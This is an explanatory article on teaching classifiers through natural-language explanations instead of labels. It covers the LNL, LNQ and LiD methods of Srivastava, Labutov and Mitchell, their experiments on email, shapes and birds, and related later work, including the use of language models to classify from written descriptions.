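# Teaching classifiers by explanation: the work of Tom Mitchell, Shashank Srivastava and Igor Labutov

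## Teaching a classifier by explaining instead of labeling

Programs that sort items into categories usually learn from examples that people have labeled. A spam filter, for instance, learns from messages that users have marked as spam or not spam. Between 2017 and 2019, Shashank Srivastava, Igor Labutov and Tom Mitchell, computer scientists who worked together at Carnegie Mellon University, published three methods for training such a program partly or wholly from sentences in which a person describes the category.

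In one example from *Joint Concept Learning and Semantic Parsing from Natural Language Explanations*, by Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell (2017), a professor gets many emails from people who want a postdoc position (a temporary research job after the doctorate) and would like an email assistant to recognize them. The professor could label scores of emails, one at a time, as postdoc inquiries or something else. But the professor already knows what these emails look like, and it is faster to describe them. The paper imagines the professor saying: "These inquiries usually seek a postdoc opportunity and include a CV". A human secretary could start work from that sentence, and the problem is to get a program to use it too.

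### Concepts, classifiers and the F1 score

In this work, a concept is a yes-or-no category, or formally, a function that returns true or false for every item in some domain. For example, "postdoc inquiry" is a concept whose domain is emails. Srivastava and colleagues also mention negative product reviews, check in chess and fraud in credit histories. A classifier is a program that decides whether an item belongs to a concept. A labeled example is an item that a person has marked as belonging or not belonging.

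A classifier that learns only from labeled examples picks up patterns in them, such as words that appear often in the emails marked "yes" and rarely in the others. With few examples, many of these patterns are coincidences. If the professor has marked three postdoc inquiries and all three came from Gmail addresses, the classifier will treat a Gmail address as good evidence of a postdoc inquiry.

Counting right answers is a poor way to score a classifier when the concept is rare. Suppose that 10 of 100 emails are postdoc inquiries. A classifier that answers "no" every time is right about 90 of them and is no use to anyone. Researchers therefore look at precision and recall. Precision is the share of the flagged items that really belong to the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's items that the classifier flags. If a classifier flags 8 emails and 6 of those are postdoc inquiries,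 its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.60. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A classifier that flags all 100 emails has perfect recall but a precision of 0.10, which gives an F1 score of 0.18. A plain average would have given it 0.55.

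### Turning a sentence into a test

Before a program can use the professor's sentence, it needs a version of the sentence that it can check against an email. That version is a logical form: a formal expression of the sentence's meaning that a computer can evaluate as true or false for an item. The program that turns sentences into logical forms is a semantic parser. For the sentence "The subject contains the word postdoc", Srivastava and colleagues give this logical form:

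`getPhraseMention(subject, stringVal('postdoc'))`

The expression is easiest to read from the inside out. `stringVal` takes text from the teacher's sentence, here "postdoc", as the phrase to search for. `subject` is the part of the email to search. `getPhraseMention` returns true if that exact phrase occurs there, and false otherwise.

Suppose an invented email has the subject line "Inquiry about a postdoc position". The search finds "postdoc", so the logical form is true for this email and the program records a 1. A second invented email has the subject line "Lab meeting moved to Friday", and its body mentions that the new postdoc will be presenting. The logical form covers only the subject line, so it is false for this email and the program records a 0.

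If the parser had mistakenly produced `body` instead of `subject`, the email about the lab meeting would have passed. A parser has to choose among many candidate logical forms for the same sentence, and some are absurd. Srivastava and colleagues mention a wrong candidate that would have the program search the attachment for the word "usually".

Longer sentences need a combination of tests. The professor's sentence about postdoc opportunities and CVs becomes two tests joined by `and`. The first checks the email for wording close in meaning to "seek postdoc opportunity", and the second checks the attachment for "CV".

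The result of such a test, a 1 or a 0, is only a clue to whether an email is a postdoc inquiry. An invitation with the subject line "Postdoc appreciation lunch" passes the test for the word "postdoc", and a real inquiry with the subject line "Joining your group" fails it. In machine learning such a clue is called a feature, and the classifier still needs a way to learn how much weight to give it.

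### Why explain at all

One of two reasons Srivastava and colleagues give for teaching in language is that labeling large numbers of items is an unnatural way to teach. Nobody would train a new secretary by handing over a stack of sorted emails without explaining what distinguishes them. Labutov argued similarly in the abstract of a talk that people, who now talk to devices such as Siri and Alexa, might teach machines much as they teach one another, through conversation and demonstration as well as examples.

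The other reason is that personal concepts never accumulate enough labels. Postdoc inquiries and students' questions about a course matter to a professor, but they are among the many categories that mean little to most other email users. The maker of a spam filter can pool labels from all its users, but a professor has nobody to pool labels with for these private categories. The professor would also have to label scores of emails for each new category.

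The shortage of labels is the stronger argument, because it follows from how few people share the concept. The argument that explaining is natural rests on the comparison with a secretary. The experiments in the 2017 paper did not compare how long people take to label and to explain, so they don't show how much effort a teacher saves. Some concepts are also hard to explain. In *Learning to Ask for Conversational Machine Learning*, Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell (2019) concede that it may be impossible to describe a handwritten digit by its individual pixels, although people recognize digits at a glance and could easily label them.

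A programmer also has to write the logical language for each new domain, with predicates like `getPhraseMention`, and list the words that trigger them. Srivastava and colleagues respond in the 2017 paper that this work is done only once per domain. Once it is done for email, it covers every concept that any email user may want to teach. This makes the approach most attractive for domains with many small concepts. They chose personal email for their experiments because its concepts are highly individual and labels for them are scarce.

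### Mitchell's earlier work and the Carnegie Mellon group

Mitchell had worked on learning from explanations three decades before, at Rutgers University, but those explanations were formal proofs. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, described a method by which a program learns a general rule from a single example. The program starts with four things:

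- a definition of the concept
- one example of it
- a set of rules and facts about the domain, called the domain theory
- a requirement on the terms in which the finished rule must be stated

One of their illustrations is the concept "safe to stack," which applies to a pair of objects if the lower one is not fragile or the upper one is lighter. The program cannot apply this definition directly because its data record properties such as volume, density and color, but not which object is lighter. In the example, a red box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1 sits on a blue end table.

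The program first proves that the example fits the definition. Weight is volume times density, so the box weighs 0.1. An end table weighs 5 by default, so the box is lighter and the stacking is safe. The colors play no part in the proof, so the program drops them. It then works backward through the proof to find the general conditions under which every step would still hold. This produces a rule the program can apply to recorded properties: an object is safe to stack on an end table if its volume times its density is less than 5.

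Mitchell and colleagues thus replaced a large number of examples with knowledge of the domain, but the program had to have that knowledge already, in logical notation, along with a definition of the concept. Nobody has a domain theory of postdoc inquiries, and the professor's remark that they usually include a CV doesn't prove whether any single email is one. A method that learns from such remarks therefore has to treat them as evidence. In their 2017 paper, Srivastava and colleagues list explanation-based learning among earlier approaches and point out that none of them dealt with learning from natural language.

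By 2014 Mitchell was head of the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's profile *Tom Mitchell*, he founded the department, the first of its kind, and served as interim dean of the School of Computer Science in 2018 and 2019. He is still a professor at the university. Srivastava earned his doctorate in the department in 2018 and became an assistant professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Labutov came to the department from Cornell as a postdoc with Mitchell. In June 2018 he co-founded LAER AI, which built search tools for businesses. The legal services company Epiq bought it in 2024, and Labutov is now chief AI officer of Epiq's legal business, according to Epiq's profile *Igor Labutov*.

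Yahoo paid for much of the research. In February 2014 Carnegie Mellon University (2014) announced InMind, a five-year, $10 million partnership with the company to develop phone software that adapts to the individual user. Mitchell directed it at the university with Justine Cassell, then head of the Human-Computer Interaction Institute there. The 2017 paper acknowledges InMind's support, as does *Zero-shot Learning of Classifiers from Natural Language Quantification* (Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell, 2018). Srivastava also held an InMind fellowship in 2016–17, according to UNC Chapel Hill's profile *Shashank Srivastava*. He and Labutov did the work for the 2019 paper at Carnegie Mellon but had left by the time it appeared. Mitchell's group also built LIA, a phone assistant that users teach new commands in ordinary language.

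### Labels, features and strengths

A teacher's sentence can supply a label for one item, a feature to look for, or a statement of how strongly a feature indicates the concept. The 2017 paper illustrates each with spam. "This email is spam" is a label. Saying that the word "Viagra" indicates spam names a feature. "Spam emails rarely come from edu extensions" also names a feature, the sender's address, and "rarely" gives a rough idea of how often spam comes from such addresses. The three methods differ in which of these they use.

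The 2017 method, LNL (Learning from Natural Language), takes only the feature from each sentence and ignores words like "always" and "usually". In one example parse from Srivastava and colleagues, a sentence saying that spam is "rarely" from a Yahoo or Gmail address turns into a flat "not". LNL learns how much weight to give each feature from labeled examples. If a feature is true of most of the emails that the professor has marked as postdoc inquiries and few of the others, the classifier learns to rely on it. LNL therefore cannot train a classifier from explanations alone, although it can manage with about ten labeled examples.

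Only the 2018 method, LNQ (Learning from Natural Quantification), needs no labeled examples. It uses both the feature and the strength, and takes the strength from quantifiers, which are words for how often something holds. Srivastava and colleagues set "usually" at a probability of 0.70, so they treat "emails that I reply to are usually important" as meaning that about 70% of the emails with a reply are important. The program then looks for a classifier whose predictions on unlabeled emails roughly agree with such statements. The email test of LNQ still added ten labeled examples, because very few of the sentences collected for some categories contained a quantifier. The label-free results come from other domains. In an October 2018 talk, *Learning Classifiers from Natural Language Explanations*, Srivastava (2018) also described one method as combining explanations with a small number of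 labeled examples and the other as requiring none.

LiD (Learning with Interactive Dialog), the 2019 method, uses labels, features and strengths. At each turn, the program can ask the teacher to label a particular email or explain the concept. Srivastava and colleagues argue that realistic teaching mixes labels and explanations, and that conversation lets a teacher give both through one familiar interface. The program can also check how it parsed the last explanation by asking a question that begins "Did you mean". If the teacher says no, the program discards the explanation and asks for something else.

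## Learning from explanations and ten labeled examples

LNL, the 2017 method, starts from about ten labeled emails and a set of explanations. Nobody marks the correct logical form for each explanation, so the semantic parser and the classifier both have to learn from the same labels. Srivastava and colleagues make this possible by treating a reading of a sentence as more likely to be what the teacher meant if it helps to tell postdoc inquiries from other emails.

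### From a sentence to candidate logical forms

A programmer first writes the logical language for email. It has predicates for exact search, wording close in meaning to a phrase, kinds of things such as sums of money, text at the beginning or end of an email, and length. The programmer also writes a lexicon, which links trigger words to parts of this language. For example, the entry for "subject" marks the word as a noun phrase that stands for the email's subject line. An existing algorithm then adds more entries.

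The parser combines these entries according to grammar rules, usually in several ways, and gives each candidate logical form a probability:

p(l | s) ∝ exp(θ · φ(s, l))

Here s is the explanation and l is a candidate logical form. The list φ(s, l) contains numbers that record, among other things, which lexicon entries and grammar rules produced l, and θ holds a weight for each number. The sign ∝ means that the parser rescales the results to add up to 1. Before training, the parser picks the right logical form for only 1% of the explanations.

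### Training the parser and the classifier together

Each explanation is either true or false of each email. LNL treats that truth value as a hidden feature, z, because it isn't given the correct logical form to check. The parser computes the probability that z is true by adding up the probabilities of the logical forms that are true of the email. The classifier then predicts the email's label from these features.

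Training should make the correct labels as probable as possible, whatever the hidden values are. With 30 explanations, each email has 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible combinations of hidden values. Srivastava and colleagues therefore work with a lower bound on the log probability of the label:

log p(y | x, S) ≥ Σ q(z) [log p(y | z, x) + log p(z | x, S)] + H(q)

In this formula, y is the label, x is the email, S is the set of explanations and z now stands for the whole list of truth values. The sum runs over all possible lists. The distribution q(z) is the current guess about how probable each list is, and H(q) is its entropy, which measures how spread out the guess is. The bound holds for any q, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms.

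The bound is useful because the first term in the brackets depends only on the classifier and the second only on the parser, so LNL can improve each separately while the shared guess q keeps them consistent. LNL trains both with expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating hidden values and refitting the model to those estimates.

In the E-step, LNL holds the parser and the classifier fixed and updates the guess for one explanation at a time:

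qⱼ(zⱼ) ∝ exp(E[log p(y | z, x)] + log p(zⱼ | x, sⱼ))

The subscript j denotes one explanation, and E is an average over the current guesses about all the others. A truth value is therefore considered more likely if it fits the email's label and if the parser gives it a high probability. In the M-step, LNL holds the guesses fixed, refits the classifier to them, and shifts the parser's weights toward logical forms whose truth values match them.

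An invented illustration shows one E-step at work. Suppose an email carries the label "yes", and an explanation has two candidate readings. The parser gives probability 0.4 to a reading that is true of this email and 0.6 to one that is false. The classifier here is naive Bayes, which estimates how often each feature holds among examples and among non-examples. Its current estimate is that this feature holds for 80% of the positive emails. The two weights are:

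- true: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32
- false: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

Dividing by their sum, 0.44, gives the true reading a probability of about 0.73, up from 0.4. Suppose that on an email labeled "no" the first reading is false and the second is true, and that the feature holds for 10% of negative emails. The first reading's weight is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the second's is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the first reading's probability again rises from 0.4, this time to about 0.86. The M-step then moves the parser toward the first reading.

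Both emails count in favor of the first reading because it separates them. The absurd reading, which searches the attachment for the word "usually", is false of nearly every email, so it does little to separate emails. The method depends on the teacher's explanation being useful. With only ten labels, a wrong reading can separate the emails by luck, and LNL would then learn the wrong meaning.

### The email experiment

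Srivastava and colleagues had 146 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk write 1,030 emails in response to seven prompts, one of which asked them to imagine requesting a meeting with a colleague. They rejected the Enron archive, a well-known collection of real corporate email, because outsiders would struggle to explain its contents. In a second task, workers saw a prompt and a sample inbox in which half the emails were examples of the concept, and wrote up to five explanations. A quiz filtered out careless workers, leaving 235 explanations, 30 to 35 for each concept.

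The table shows F1 scores with ten labeled emails, averaged over ten random draws. The bag-of-words classifier looks only at which words an email contains, and the bigram version adds pairs of neighboring words. Both learn from labels alone. Keyword filtering also uses explanations, but only the nearly 30% that mention specific keywords, which the researchers picked out by hand. The last column replaces the parser's output with logical forms that the researchers wrote themselves. LR stands for logistic regression, which learns a weight for each feature, and NB for naive Bayes.

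| Concept | Bag of words | Bigrams | Keyword filtering | LNL (LR) | LNL (NB) | Hand-annotated parses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONTACT | 0.510 | 0.525 | 0.521 | 0.608 | 0.628 | 0.661 |
| EMPLOYEE | 0.354 | 0.385 | 0.429 | 0.351 | 0.370 | 0.397 |
| EVENT | 0.381 | 0.426 | 0.412 | 0.568 | 0.453 | 0.677 |
| HUMOR | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.425 | 0.570 | 0.590 | 0.572 |
| MEETING | 0.455 | 0.458 | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.732 | 0.777 |
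| POLICY | 0.588 | 0.668 | 0.748 | 0.898 | 0.878 | 0.917 |
| REMINDER | 0.415 | 0.423 | 0.392 | 0.437 | 0.414 | 0.487 |
| Average | 0.455 | 0.487 | 0.522 | 0.598 | 0.581 | 0.641 |

The paper's abstract reports a 30% relative improvement over competitive methods. That figure fits the comparison with bag of words, which the better version of LNL beats by 31%. It gains 23% over bigrams, the best method that uses only labels, and 15% over keyword filtering. The gain over keyword filtering is the fairer measure of what parsing adds, since both methods use the teachers' sentences. Srivastava and colleagues also tried scoring how well each explanation's wording aligned with each email, without parsing the explanation. This method averaged 0.419, below bag of words. Adding bag-of-words features to LNL raised its average to 0.649, so the explanations and the emails' own words carry partly different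 information.

The clear exception is EMPLOYEE, the category for emails in which a boss asks an employee to do something, where both versions of LNL scored below bigrams and keyword filtering. Better parsing would not have fixed this, because even the hand-annotated parses reached only 0.397, less than keyword filtering. The explanations were probably the problem. A request from a boss looks much like other office email, and workers may have had trouble saying what sets it apart.

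### Why a poor parser was good enough

After training, LNL's parser matched the hand-annotated logical form exactly for about 30% of explanations. A parser trained in the usual way, on sentences paired with their correct logical forms, did so for 63%. Yet LNL's average F1 score was 0.598, not far below the 0.641 obtained with correct parses.

One reason is that an exact match is a stricter test than classification requires. A logical form that searches the whole email for "postdoc" counts as wrong if the correct one searches only the body, but the two agree on most emails. In about 5% of cases the forms differed only in how they were written, for example by checking whether the sender equals the recipient instead of whether the recipient equals the sender. The explanations also overlap, so a bad parse of one does little harm if another contains the same information. When Srivastava and colleagues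 simulated parsers of varying accuracy, classification improved with better parsing, but the gains tapered off.

The parser's logical language could not express about a quarter of the explanations. One worker wrote that the emails came from "weird addresses", for example, and the language had no predicate for weirdness. LNL marks such sentences `unknown` and counts them as false of every email, which amounts to ignoring them. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a program could ask the teacher what a weird address is.

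LNL needs a new logical language in each domain, and the experiment doesn't show how well it would do even on real email. The workers who wrote the emails and those who explained them saw the same prompts, so the emails are probably more typical of their concepts than those in a real inbox. Each concept's 30 or more explanations also came from at least six people, because no worker could write more than five per concept, whereas the professor who wants to catch postdoc inquiries would be teaching alone.

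### Simple parsers with filters

In 2018, a Stanford-led group questioned whether the parser needed training at all. *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, by Hancock, Varma and colleagues, presented BabbleLabble, in which a teacher labels an example and explains the label. For instance, the teacher might mark two people in a news sentence as married because the words "his wife" come right before the second name.

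A parser with 200 hand-written rule templates turns the explanation into several small programs, each of which outputs "yes", "no" or nothing for a given example. BabbleLabble discards programs that mislabel the teacher's own example, give the same answer for every example, or duplicate another program. It runs the rest on thousands of unlabeled examples and combines their outputs into labels, giving less weight to programs that often conflict with others. An ordinary classifier then trains on those labels.

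Hancock and colleagues tested this on finding married couples in news articles, chemicals that cause diseases, and interactions between proteins. Thirty explanations gave an average F1 score of 0.466. Writing them took people about as long as labeling 60 examples, which gave a score of only 0.302. Replacing the parser with a perfect one, simulated by hand, raised the score only to 0.468. The filters mattered far more. Without them, the score fell to 0.312.

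However, the language was easier than in the email experiment. Hancock and colleagues showed their annotators the predicates that the parser supported, with examples. For the disease task, someone wrote the explanations by translating existing Python code into English. The benefit of better parsing also depended on how the system used the parses. When Hancock and colleagues fed them to a classifier as features, as LNL does but without LNL's joint training, a perfect parser raised the average from 0.371 to 0.423. So a simple parser suffices when filters and plenty of unlabeled data can make up for its mistakes, but parsing may still matter when they can't.

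They also found that a correct parse is often not the most useful one. For 57% of the correctly parsed programs they tried, changing a single predicate gave a more accurate program. One teacher labeled a couple as married because "husband" came immediately before the first person's name. Taken literally, that rule was correct 13.6% of the time, while a version with "husband" before the second person's name was correct 66.2% of the time.

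### Replacing the parser with a language model

Srivastava later dropped the hand-built logical language. For *CLUES*, Menon, Ghosh and Srivastava (2022) collected 36 classification tasks from real tables and generated 144 artificial ones. Each item is a table row, which might list a mushroom's odor and gill color, and an explanation might be "mushrooms with a pungent odor are poisonous."

Their model, ExEnt, builds on RoBERTa, a language model trained on large amounts of text. They used a version further trained to judge entailment, which means whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. ExEnt compares the row with each explanation. It counts support toward the label the explanation names and contradiction toward the other labels, then averages over all the explanations.

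Menon and colleagues trained ExEnt on 20 of the real tasks and tested it on the other 16, for which it had explanations but no labeled examples. ExEnt did 18% better, in relative terms, than a version of RoBERTa given no explanations. Adding the explanations to RoBERTa's input did not help.

ExEnt still required some hand work. For the real tasks, the researchers marked which label each explanation mentioned and whether it assigned or ruled out that label. Negation and nested conditions reduced the model's gains, and explanations with quantifiers gave it no advantage. The tasks were also hard for people. Crowdworkers who wrote explanations after seeing labeled examples classified 64% of new items correctly, compared with 55% for those who had only the explanations. In 2023 Srivastava's group at UNC Chapel Hill noted that the performance of such classifiers often varies unpredictably between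 different explanations of the same task.

### Classifying from a written description today

A large language model can take a description of a concept as its instructions, with no lexicon or training for the task. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, tested this in a setting close to the one LNL was meant for, where people teach personal concepts. They asked 37 people with no programming experience to build filters for YouTube comments they personally would want to remove. Each person spent 15 minutes on each of three methods: labeling comments, writing keyword rules, and describing unwanted comments to GPT-4.

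Descriptions gave F1 scores 0.141 higher than labels and 0.105 higher than rules. The gain came from higher recall, meaning the filters caught more of the unwanted comments. But progress soon stalled, and on average people using descriptions reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes. People found labeling easiest when they knew what they disliked but could not put it into words.

Newer models apply written descriptions about as well as careful people do. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They classified the texts themselves and had 13 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, do the same from identical written instructions. Except for one older, weaker model, the models' labels matched the researchers' about as often as the researchers' labels matched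 one another's. The models' labels also tended to differ on the texts that divided the researchers, and clarifying one vague set of instructions improved agreement among both models and researchers. For categories like these, the wording of the description now limits accuracy more than the model's ability to apply it.

Agreement of this kind does not prove that a model follows the description, because it may have already learned what a word like "protest" usually means. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested this by swapping definitions among labels, so that the label "rally" might be given the definition of a march. On news reports of protests, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions 10.75% of the time and kept to the original labels 55.8% of the time. Fine-tuning, or further training on labeled examples, strengthened the models' tendency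 to keep to the original labels but did not reliably make them follow definitions.

Mishra and colleagues tested only older open-weight models, so the leading models of 2026 may do better. Swapped definitions are also an extreme test, since no teacher would describe a rally as a march. But a professor may well give "important" a meaning of their own, and a model that assumes the usual meaning would sort the email wrongly. LNL avoids this error because it doesn't use the concept's name to make predictions.

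Labels also remain valuable when a category's description carries little information. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) compares how well language models given no labeled examples and smaller models trained on labels sort attacks by type. For bombings, the best language model scored 0.95 and the best trained model scored 0.96. For the category "Unknown", which human coders use when nothing else fits, the language models scored between 0.03 and 0.09, while the trained models scored 0.61 and 0.65.

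## Learning without labels, and asking the teacher questions

LNQ, the 2018 method, uses words like "usually" in place of labels, so it has to extract more information from each sentence than LNL does.

### From a sentence to a constraint

From "emails that I reply to are usually important", LNQ extracts a feature (the email got a reply), a label (important), a strength ("usually") and a constraint type. The type records which group of emails the strength applies to. Srivastava and colleagues argue that most descriptions of concepts fall into three types:

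- P(y|x), the probability of the label given the feature. "Emails that I reply to are usually important" means that 70% of the emails with a reply are important.
- P(x|y), the probability of the feature given the label. "I often reply to important emails" means that 50% of the important emails got a reply.
- P(y), the overall probability of the label. "I rarely get important emails" means that 10% of all emails are important.

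A semantic parser like LNL's finds the feature and the label. A small classifier then picks the type from grammatical cues, such as whether the feature comes before the label and whether a word like "if" or "that" introduces it. The researchers trained this classifier on 80 sentences about animals and used it unchanged in every domain. LNQ sets the strength from the first word in the sentence that appears on a fixed list. "Always" counts as 0.95, "usually" as 0.70, "most" as 0.60, "often" as 0.50, "sometimes" as 0.30, "rarely" as 0.10 and "never" as 0.05.

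These numbers come from the researchers' intuition. Srivastava and colleagues call them "purely subjective" on their conference poster, which lists "rarely" as 0.05. Some choices are odd, such as setting "frequently" at 0.30, well below "often".

### Fitting a classifier to advice

Suppose a professor has 100 unlabeled emails and has replied to 20 of them. If "usually" means a probability of 0.70, the statement "Emails that I reply to are usually important" implies that about 0.70 × 20 = 14 of those 20 are important. If the current classifier gives each of the 20 a 40% chance of being important, the expected number is only 8, so training should raise it toward 14.

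LNQ does this with posterior regularization, a training method that pulls a model's predictions on unlabeled data toward stated constraints. In its strict form, the method maximizes

J(θ) = L(θ) − min KL(q ‖ p(Y|X)), over all q in Q

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, and L(θ) measures how well the model explains the data. The classifier's probabilities for the unlabeled emails are p(Y|X). Q is the set of all probability assignments q that satisfy every constraint exactly, and the KL divergence measures how far an assignment is from the classifier's probabilities. The formula therefore penalizes the classifier for the distance between its probabilities and the nearest assignment that fits all the advice.

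The strict form fails when a teacher's statements conflict. Suppose the professor adds, "I rarely get important emails." That implies 10 important emails out of 100, and 14 of the 20 with replies can't be among them. Q is then empty. Srivastava and colleagues therefore use a relaxed form, which replaces the requirement with a penalty:

J′(θ, q) = L(θ) − KL(q ‖ p(Y|X)) − λ ‖E[φ(X, Y)] − b‖²

The last term adds up the squared differences between the numbers q implies and those the teacher's sentences imply. They set λ, the weight of this penalty, to 0.1. Since the penalty is now finite for every assignment, conflicting statements lead to a compromise.

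Training again uses expectation-maximization. In the E-step, LNQ looks for the q with the smallest sum of penalty and KL divergence. In the example with the single sentence about replies, staying at 8 important emails would give a penalty of 0.1 × 6² = 3.6. Moving to 14 would remove the penalty but give a KL divergence of about 3.7. The sum is smallest at about 11 emails, where it is 1.8. In the M-step, LNQ refits the classifier to these new probabilities. The two steps run 20 times in all, and later rounds bring the number closer to 14 unless other advice pulls it back.

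"I often reply to important emails" differs because it sets a share of the important emails, whose number is also unknown. Suppose the classifier estimates that 30 emails are important and that 8 of those got replies. The sentence implies that half of the important emails got replies, which would be 15. But the classifier can also satisfy it by lowering its estimate of important emails to 16 and keeping the 8 replies. If LNQ treats one type of sentence as the other, it can push the classifier in the wrong direction.

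### Shapes, birds and emails

Srivastava and colleagues tested LNQ without labels on 50 generated tasks in which the concept was a "selected shape". Each shape had attributes such as size, border and fill color, and a random process set how strongly each attribute was associated with the concept. Because the researchers knew this process, they could calculate the best accuracy any classifier could reach. Crowdworkers studied labeled shapes and wrote about four sentences per task, such as "Selected shapes occasionally have a yellow fill". LNQ was given these sentences and 100 unlabeled shapes.

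| Method or person | Trained on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible classifier | Known probabilities | 0.831 |
| Human teachers | Labeled shapes | 0.802 |
| LNQ | Sentences, unlabeled shapes | 0.751 |
| Logistic regression | Eight labeled shapes | 0.737 |
| Human learners | Sentences | 0.734 |
| LNQ, strengths rounded to 0 or 1 | Sentences, unlabeled shapes | 0.679 |
| LNQ, one strength for all quantifiers | Sentences, unlabeled shapes | 0.545 |
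| Random guessing | Nothing | 0.524 |

Four sentences thus gave about the same score as eight labels. The paper describes the choice of eight as arbitrary, and the poster lists ten labels for the same score. Logistic regression would presumably overtake LNQ with more labels.

The near-random score with a single strength doesn't show how much the exact strengths matter, because that version also lost the difference between evidence for the concept and evidence against it. It gave every quantifier the average of the values on the list, which is close to one half, and a statement that half of the blue shapes belong to the concept gives almost no information about blue shapes. Rounding the strengths to 0 or 1 keeps the difference between evidence for and against, and gets 0.679. The finer differences between words like "usually" and "sometimes" add the remaining 0.07.

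Even the teachers, who had seen labeled shapes, scored significantly below the best possible classifier when quizzed on new ones. Many of LNQ's worst results came from sentences with bad grammar or false information, and others from parsing errors such as a missed "not". The human learners did slightly worse than LNQ. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have contributed. LNQ also had 100 unlabeled shapes to check the sentences against, while the human learners had only the sentences.

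The bird tests used photographs of ten species, with 53 attributes, such as a striped crown, already recorded for each bird. LNQ again did about as well as logistic regression, which this time was trained on ten labels. LNQ also consistently beat an older method that handles only P(y|x) statements, even when the researchers gave that method the same strengths and parses. On the emails from the 2017 experiment, LNQ beat LNL in six of the seven categories, but in that test both methods also had ten labeled emails.

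### What "usually" means

LNQ discards every sentence without a quantifier, even a simple one like "Emails from my boss are important." Only about a third of the sentences in the email data contain a quantifier, so most of what the teachers wrote goes unused.

The strength of a word also varies with the speaker and the subject. When Srivastava and colleagues compared the sentences about shapes with the labeled data, "likely" meant a much higher probability than 0.70, and "sometimes" covered too wide a range for any single number to fit. They did not use these measurements to improve LNQ, because making them requires labels, which LNQ is meant to do without. Small changes to the probabilities LNQ assigns to words made little difference to accuracy.

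A program can instead learn the strengths on one set of labeled tasks and apply them to new ones. *LaSQuE* (Ghosh, Menon and Srivastava, 2022) does this by extending ExEnt, the model that checks whether a table row supports an explanation. If a quantifier has strength p, support for the explanation counts with weight p toward the label the explanation names and with weight 1 − p toward the other labels. Training adjusts p for each quantifier. The researchers tried starting from the 2018 numbers, from random numbers, and from random numbers with a penalty for ranking quantifiers in the wrong order, such as "often" above "likely".

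On artificial tasks, these versions beat ExEnt by 5.0, 2.0 and 5.2 percentage points. The order of the words was as useful as the numbers. Without either, the model learned sensible strengths only for simple two-way tasks. However, the program that generated the artificial tasks used the 2018 numbers to decide how often each statement held, so the good result for those numbers doesn't show that they match ordinary speech.

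On real tasks, LaSQuE did no better than earlier models until the researchers first trained it on the artificial tasks. With that training and a gradual move from tasks with two classes to tasks with many, it reached 61.9% on 16 unseen tasks, a relative gain of 12.7% over ExEnt. Unlike LNQ, it keeps sentences without a quantifier, but it gives them a strength of 1, so "Emails from my boss are important" allows no exceptions. It also gives "usually" the same strength in every domain. Ghosh and colleagues point out that this can't be right for both "pungent mushrooms are usually toxic" and a sentence saying that regular smokers usually get cancer.

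In 2023, Srivastava's group at UNC Chapel Hill treated quantifiers as percentage ranges that depend on the sentence, such as 30% to 40%. A method that also accounts for why a speaker would choose one quantifier over another predicted these ranges better than a literal reading did, with a relative improvement of 20% in F1 score.

### Choosing what to ask

LNL and LNQ take whatever the teacher writes. With LiD, the 2019 method, the program chooses at each turn whether to ask for a label, an explanation or confirmation of its last parse. If it asks for a label, it picks either a random email or the one whose predicted label is least certain.

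After each answer, it retrains the classifier using LNQ's objective plus a term for labeled examples. Srivastava and colleagues divide the weight of the explanations and unlabeled data by the number of labels, so explanations dominate at first and matter less as labels accumulate.

The program learns which question to ask by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and favoring those that earn a reward. The reward is the change in the classifier's F1 score:

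reward = F1 after the answer − F1 before the answer

If an explanation raises the score from 0.40 to 0.46, the reward is 0.06. For each situation and type of question, the program keeps a table entry estimating how much the score will eventually rise, with later gains counting for less. A situation (or "state") combines the domain, the number of questions so far, the last two types of question, the parser's confidence in its last reading, and the most recent reward. During training the program usually picks the question with the highest estimate, but 20% of the time it picks at random so that it keeps testing alternatives.

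Training this way takes many conversations, so the researchers used a simulated teacher that answered from labels, explanations and hand-annotated logical forms they had already collected. After ten steps, the learned strategy did better than random questioning on 18 of 20 unseen tasks.

The paper reports the number of tasks inconsistently. It describes 67 tasks, which matches the 50 shape tasks, ten bird species and seven email categories. But it says the program trained on "the remaining 37" after 20 were set aside for testing, which makes only 57. The "37" may be a misprint for 47.

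The strategies were sensible. The program mostly asked for confirmation when the parser was unsure. It relied nearly twice as much on explanations for birds as for emails, probably because sentences about emails are harder to parse. When the researchers made the parser worse, the program asked for fewer explanations and more labels. In a separate analysis of the shape tasks, they found that teachers' first explanations helped much more than later ones.

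These patterns suggest a simple rule of asking for a few explanations first, then confirming the doubtful ones, and then asking for labels. Srivastava and colleagues compared LiD only with random questioning, so it isn't clear that learning a strategy beats a fixed rule like this one.

Twenty people then taught the program email categories, answering ten questions under each strategy. The average total reward was 0.524 with the learned strategy and 0.493 with random questions. This gain of 0.031 was smaller than the 0.056 gain in simulation on the same tasks. One likely reason is that the simulated teacher's sentences often came from the same crowdworkers whose sentences had trained the parser, so real users' wording differed more from the training data. Each person also taught a different category under each strategy, which makes such a small difference hard to interpret. On a five-point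 scale, users rated the learned strategy's questions 3.2 for naturalness and the random ones 2.9.

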